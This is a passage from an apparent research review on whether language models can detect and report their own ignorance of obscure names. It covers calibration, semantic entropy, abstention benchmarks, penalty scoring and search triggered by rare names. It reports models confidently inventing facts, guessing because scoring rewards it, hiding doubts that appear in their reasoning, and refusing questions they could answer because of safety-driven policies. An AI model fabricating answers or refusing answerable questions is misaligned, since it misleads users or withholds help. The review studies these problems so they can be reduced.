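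Of the three claims, detection has the strongest support, at least for telling well-known names from unfamiliar ones. Control is also real, but the largest effects come from unnaturally strong edits. The evidence for use is mixed, and it favours broad patterns of activity over any single feature. Anthropic's default-decline account is a claim about use, but most of the direct evidence for it comes from artificially activating or suppressing features. It is a plausible explanation for why models invent facts about half-familiar names, but nobody has yet tested it in Claude by swapping naturally occurring values, as Che and Li did in Gemma and Llama.

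## Whether models can report and act on their own ignorance

A familiarity signal inside a model helps users only if it affects what the model writes. Researchers have tested whether models can identify the names they have learned a lot about, realistically estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and decline to answer when they would probably be wrong. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it may state an answer as fact, then give it a 20% chance of being right when a user asks how sure it is.

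### Comparing two names

Li and Shi used names from their NameRank study to test whether models can report what they know. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs of names drawn from 400 real and 30 fictional ones, with a short description of each name. For each pair, the model had to choose the name it knew more specific facts about, or answer that it knew both equally well or knew neither.

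They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. It gives each name a strength, *s*, and assumes that

P(choosing A over B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

A name of strength 3 would win 75% of its comparisons with a name of strength 1. The final ranking uses the strengths that best fit all the choices.

Each model's ranking correlated moderately (0.53 to 0.61) with NameRank, the share of 36 models that recognise a name. Li and Shi report a correlation of 0.83 for the average of the three rankings, but this is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The three rankings correlated with one another at about 0.90, and averaging such similar rankings should give a correlation with NameRank of only about 0.59. The higher figure may come from a different selection of names.

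Among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no relation to how well it had described them in the main study (correlations between −0.09 and 0.04). Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflect a general sense of fame rather than each model's own knowledge. If GPT-5.5's ranking were based on its own knowledge, it should match how well GPT-5.5 described the names, and should differ from Claude's wherever the two models know different things. Rankings based on fame would be similar across models, because the same names are common in every developer's training text.

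The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the correlations suggest. Li and Shi judged each model's performance by one reply per name, scored by how much of a reference answer it covered. Names with detailed reference answers tend to get lower scores even when the model knows them well, and Li and Shi accept that the scores don't measure depth of knowledge across names. We can learn little from a near-zero correlation with such a poor measure. The descriptions may also have made the rankings similar, since a job or an award can suggest fame regardless of the name. Showing models the descriptions without the names would test this.

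Pairs in which the model had recognised only one of the two names are a fairer test.

| Model | Chose the name it knew | Chose the other name | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 9% | 16% |

A model could usually choose the name it knows just by choosing the more famous one. Li and Shi therefore looked at pairs in which more of the 36 models recognised the name that the model being tested didn't know. A model going by fame would choose the unfamiliar name in these pairs, but the three models did so at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65% of its pairs. The other two did so in 36% and mostly abstained in the rest. The three models had only 26, 14 and 69 such pairs, but the results suggest that their reports contain some information about their own knowledge.

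The models also almost never claimed to know fictional names. In 684 pairs of a fictional name and one the model knew, a model chose the fictional name only once.

Even a signal that tracked only how famous something is would be useful, because models are usually less accurate about less famous things. A chatbot could use it to decide when to search the web, but it would fail for famous names missing from that model's knowledge.

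### Confidence in a single answer

A model can get a particular fact wrong even when the name is familiar, so it also needs to assess individual answers. In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. With the right prompt, larger models gave better calibrated estimates. Li and Shi cite later work in which self-assessment got worse on questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, which include many questions about obscure things.

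A model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about obscure things. Suppose it gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. It gets 774 of 900 answers about famous things right (86%), but only 26 of 100 about obscure things. Overall it is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence about obscure things is about three times its accuracy.

The way a test scores confidence also matters. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of being right and reports a confidence of *c*. A common rule charges it the squared difference between *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected charge is

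q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = c² − 2qc + q

This is lowest when *c* equals *q*, so an accurate report gets the best score. If the penalty were the difference itself rather than its square, the model would do best to report 100% whenever *q* was above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a score in November that gives right answers more than 50 points and wrong answers fewer, with the model's confidence moving the score within each half. Whether such a score encourages accurate confidence depends on the exact formula.

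### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of this called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose five replies about the year a small museum opened are "1931", "It opened in 1931", "1928", "In 1928" and "1934". They form groups of two, two and one, which gives an entropy of about 1.5 bits. Five replies that all meant 1931 would have an entropy of 0, whatever their wording.

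High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Brzezinka's sampling test on Polish athletes used the same idea and detected wrong answers fairly well.

Entropy can't detect an invention that the model repeats every time. GPT-4o gave the same list of invented challenge titles for nine different years of Hackergame. If it also gives that list whenever someone repeats the question for a single year, the entropy is 0, as low as for a correct answer. Errors that come from a strong but wrong association are likely to be consistent too, as when GPT-4 credited the better-known author of a novel called *Choke*. Entropy should therefore work best for guesses about very obscure things, and less well when the model has learned a little about the name.

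Comparing different models' answers can catch some of the inventions that one model repeats consistently, but models sometimes invent the same thing. All five models in Churilov's package test invented 104 of the same names. Li measured how often two models give the same wrong answer about a rare fact, and found that this rate helps identify models that share weights or a training history. Agreement between two versions of the same model is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

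### Thinking and declining

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models decline to answer when they should. It used more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight. Two of the models had extra training in reasoning, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. On average, these two declined to answer 24% less often than the versions without this training.

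Giving one of these models, s1.1, more room to reason made it more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express it.

Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the open model after each stage of post-training, which helps to show where the problem arises. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model was trained on example answers and then on preferences between answers. It got worse in the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut right answers makes a model too likely to give definite ones.

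Model size made almost no difference. A prompt describing when to abstain helped without making the models much more likely to decline answerable questions.

Most of these questions are unanswerable, so they are only indirect evidence about obscurity. The most relevant are those whose answers changed after the model was trained. More accurate models tended to abstain less on these questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but thinking also reduced correct abstentions by several newer models in the Minecraft test. In Calderon and colleagues' study, however, thinking helped strong models recall rare facts. Thinking can turn some refusals into right answers and others into inventions, so a test has to count both.

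### Accuracy and declining in recent models

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, report both. Their test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models to answer only if confident, and that declining is better than a wrong answer. Like Li, they define the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions not answered correctly that got a wrong answer. The fabrication rate follows from it:

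fabrication rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The table applies this to four models from the launch in November 2025. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, given a right or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 50% |
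| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the table because it answered fewer questions, but the answers it did give were the least reliable.

The main score in AA-Omniscience is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so almost all the others would have done better by declining every question.

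By June 2026, the differences between models were even larger. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model had given the best references in Smith and colleagues' test, so a model can know a lot and still rarely decline to answer.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so later scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on the new version and GPT-6.2 Astra second. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a significant fall in hallucinations for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

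Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model's hallucination rate on the new version is 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss treats this as a share of all questions, but under Jackson and colleagues' definition it is a share of the questions not answered correctly. Those questions are at most 55% of the total, so the model gives wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions.

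AA-Omniscience doesn't grade its questions by popularity, but Li's seven-tier test grades them by difficulty, which is loosely related to obscurity. This table shows the same hallucination rate for the three hardest tiers, calculated from Li's results.

| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 94% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 38% | 25% |

When Claude Fable 5 lacked the right answer, it declined more often in the harder tiers, while GPT-5.5 nearly always answered anyway. The questions about researchers, which invite the model to admit ignorance, make up half of both tier 5 and tier 7, so they can't easily explain Claude's improvement between those tiers. The tier 5 figures are rough because each model failed fewer than 20 questions there, but the pattern fits the idea that models decline more readily when a name is completely unfamiliar than when they half-recognise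 it.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, declining to answer is never the best choice, because even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than 0 when

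p > k ÷ (1 + k)

To set the threshold at a chosen probability *t*, the penalty has to be t ÷ (1 − t). A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 preprint gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

Some hallucination tests already penalise wrong answers, but most don't state how large the penalty is, so a model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident the model should be before it answers. A single model could then do best at every confidence threshold by becoming more cautious as the threshold rises. Researchers could check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

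They also want this scoring in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence if most other tests still rewarded guessing. Their argument in the preprint is based on incentives, and they don't measure how much the change would reduce fabrication.

Artificial Analysis has adopted part of the idea. Its Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Suppose the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate, an extra guess would then raise the expected score only if it had more than about a 56% chance of being right. If accuracy were the only measure, any guess would help.

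### What declining costs

A model that declines more often avoids some wrong answers but also loses some right ones. Under penalty scoring, a cautious model and a bolder one get the same score when

k = right answers lost ÷ wrong answers avoided

If the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than this, the cautious model does better. The table gives this break-even penalty for four cases, with answers counted per 100 questions.

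| More cautious model, compared with | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Li's tier 5) | 62 | 7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, with o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 2 | 49 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-3-8B trained to decline, with the original (least popular subjects) | 1.5 | 77 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3-8B trained to decline, with the original (most popular subjects) | 15 | 32 | 0.48 |

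Claude Sonnet 4's caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which suits a user who wants to be roughly 90% certain. Li warns that refusal policies can make models with heavy safety training appear to know less than they do, by tens of percentage points, so some of Claude Sonnet 4's refusals may have little to do with ignorance.

The second row comes from OpenAI's summary, for general readers, of the 2025 preprint. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. If the newer model had answered those questions as o4-mini did, almost all of its answers would have been wrong. But each of the first two rows compares different models, which may also differ in what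 they know.

The LLaMA rows are estimates of how the effect of abstention training varies with the subject's popularity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports refusal rates after training on unassociated errors, which depend little on the subject's name. The estimates apply these rates to the mix of answers in the least and most popular groups, assuming the rates were the same in both.

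Training a model to decline questions loses almost no right answers about obscure subjects, because the original model got nearly all of those questions wrong. For popular subjects, it loses about one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoids. A developer could reduce this loss by making the model more cautious only about less popular subjects.

### Searching when a name is rare

A model that can search can answer some questions it would otherwise have to decline. Mallen et al. and Jain et al. each got better results by searching selectively, since irrelevant pages could make a model worse at answering questions about common things. QuCo-RAG, a system from 2025, decides when to search by counting how often names appear in a large collection of training text. It searches if the question contains rare names, or if two names in a sentence the model has drafted never appear together in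 that collection.

A count doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch inventions that the model repeats consistently. If the model writes in a draft that "Maze" was a Hackergame challenge and no document mentions both, the system will search even if the model's confidence is high. Counting documents that mention a pair of terms can also help with obscure facts about famous things. It works less well for facts such as the year a famous bridge opened, because a document can mention the bridge and the year without connecting them.

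Counting errors affect when the system searches. If it misses some of the names for a well-covered entity, the entity looks rare and the system searches unnecessarily. If an obscure person has a famous namesake, the name looks common and the system may not search. The second error is more harmful because the model then answers from memory.

The model still has to decline when a search finds nothing useful, which models in the Minecraft test often failed to do.
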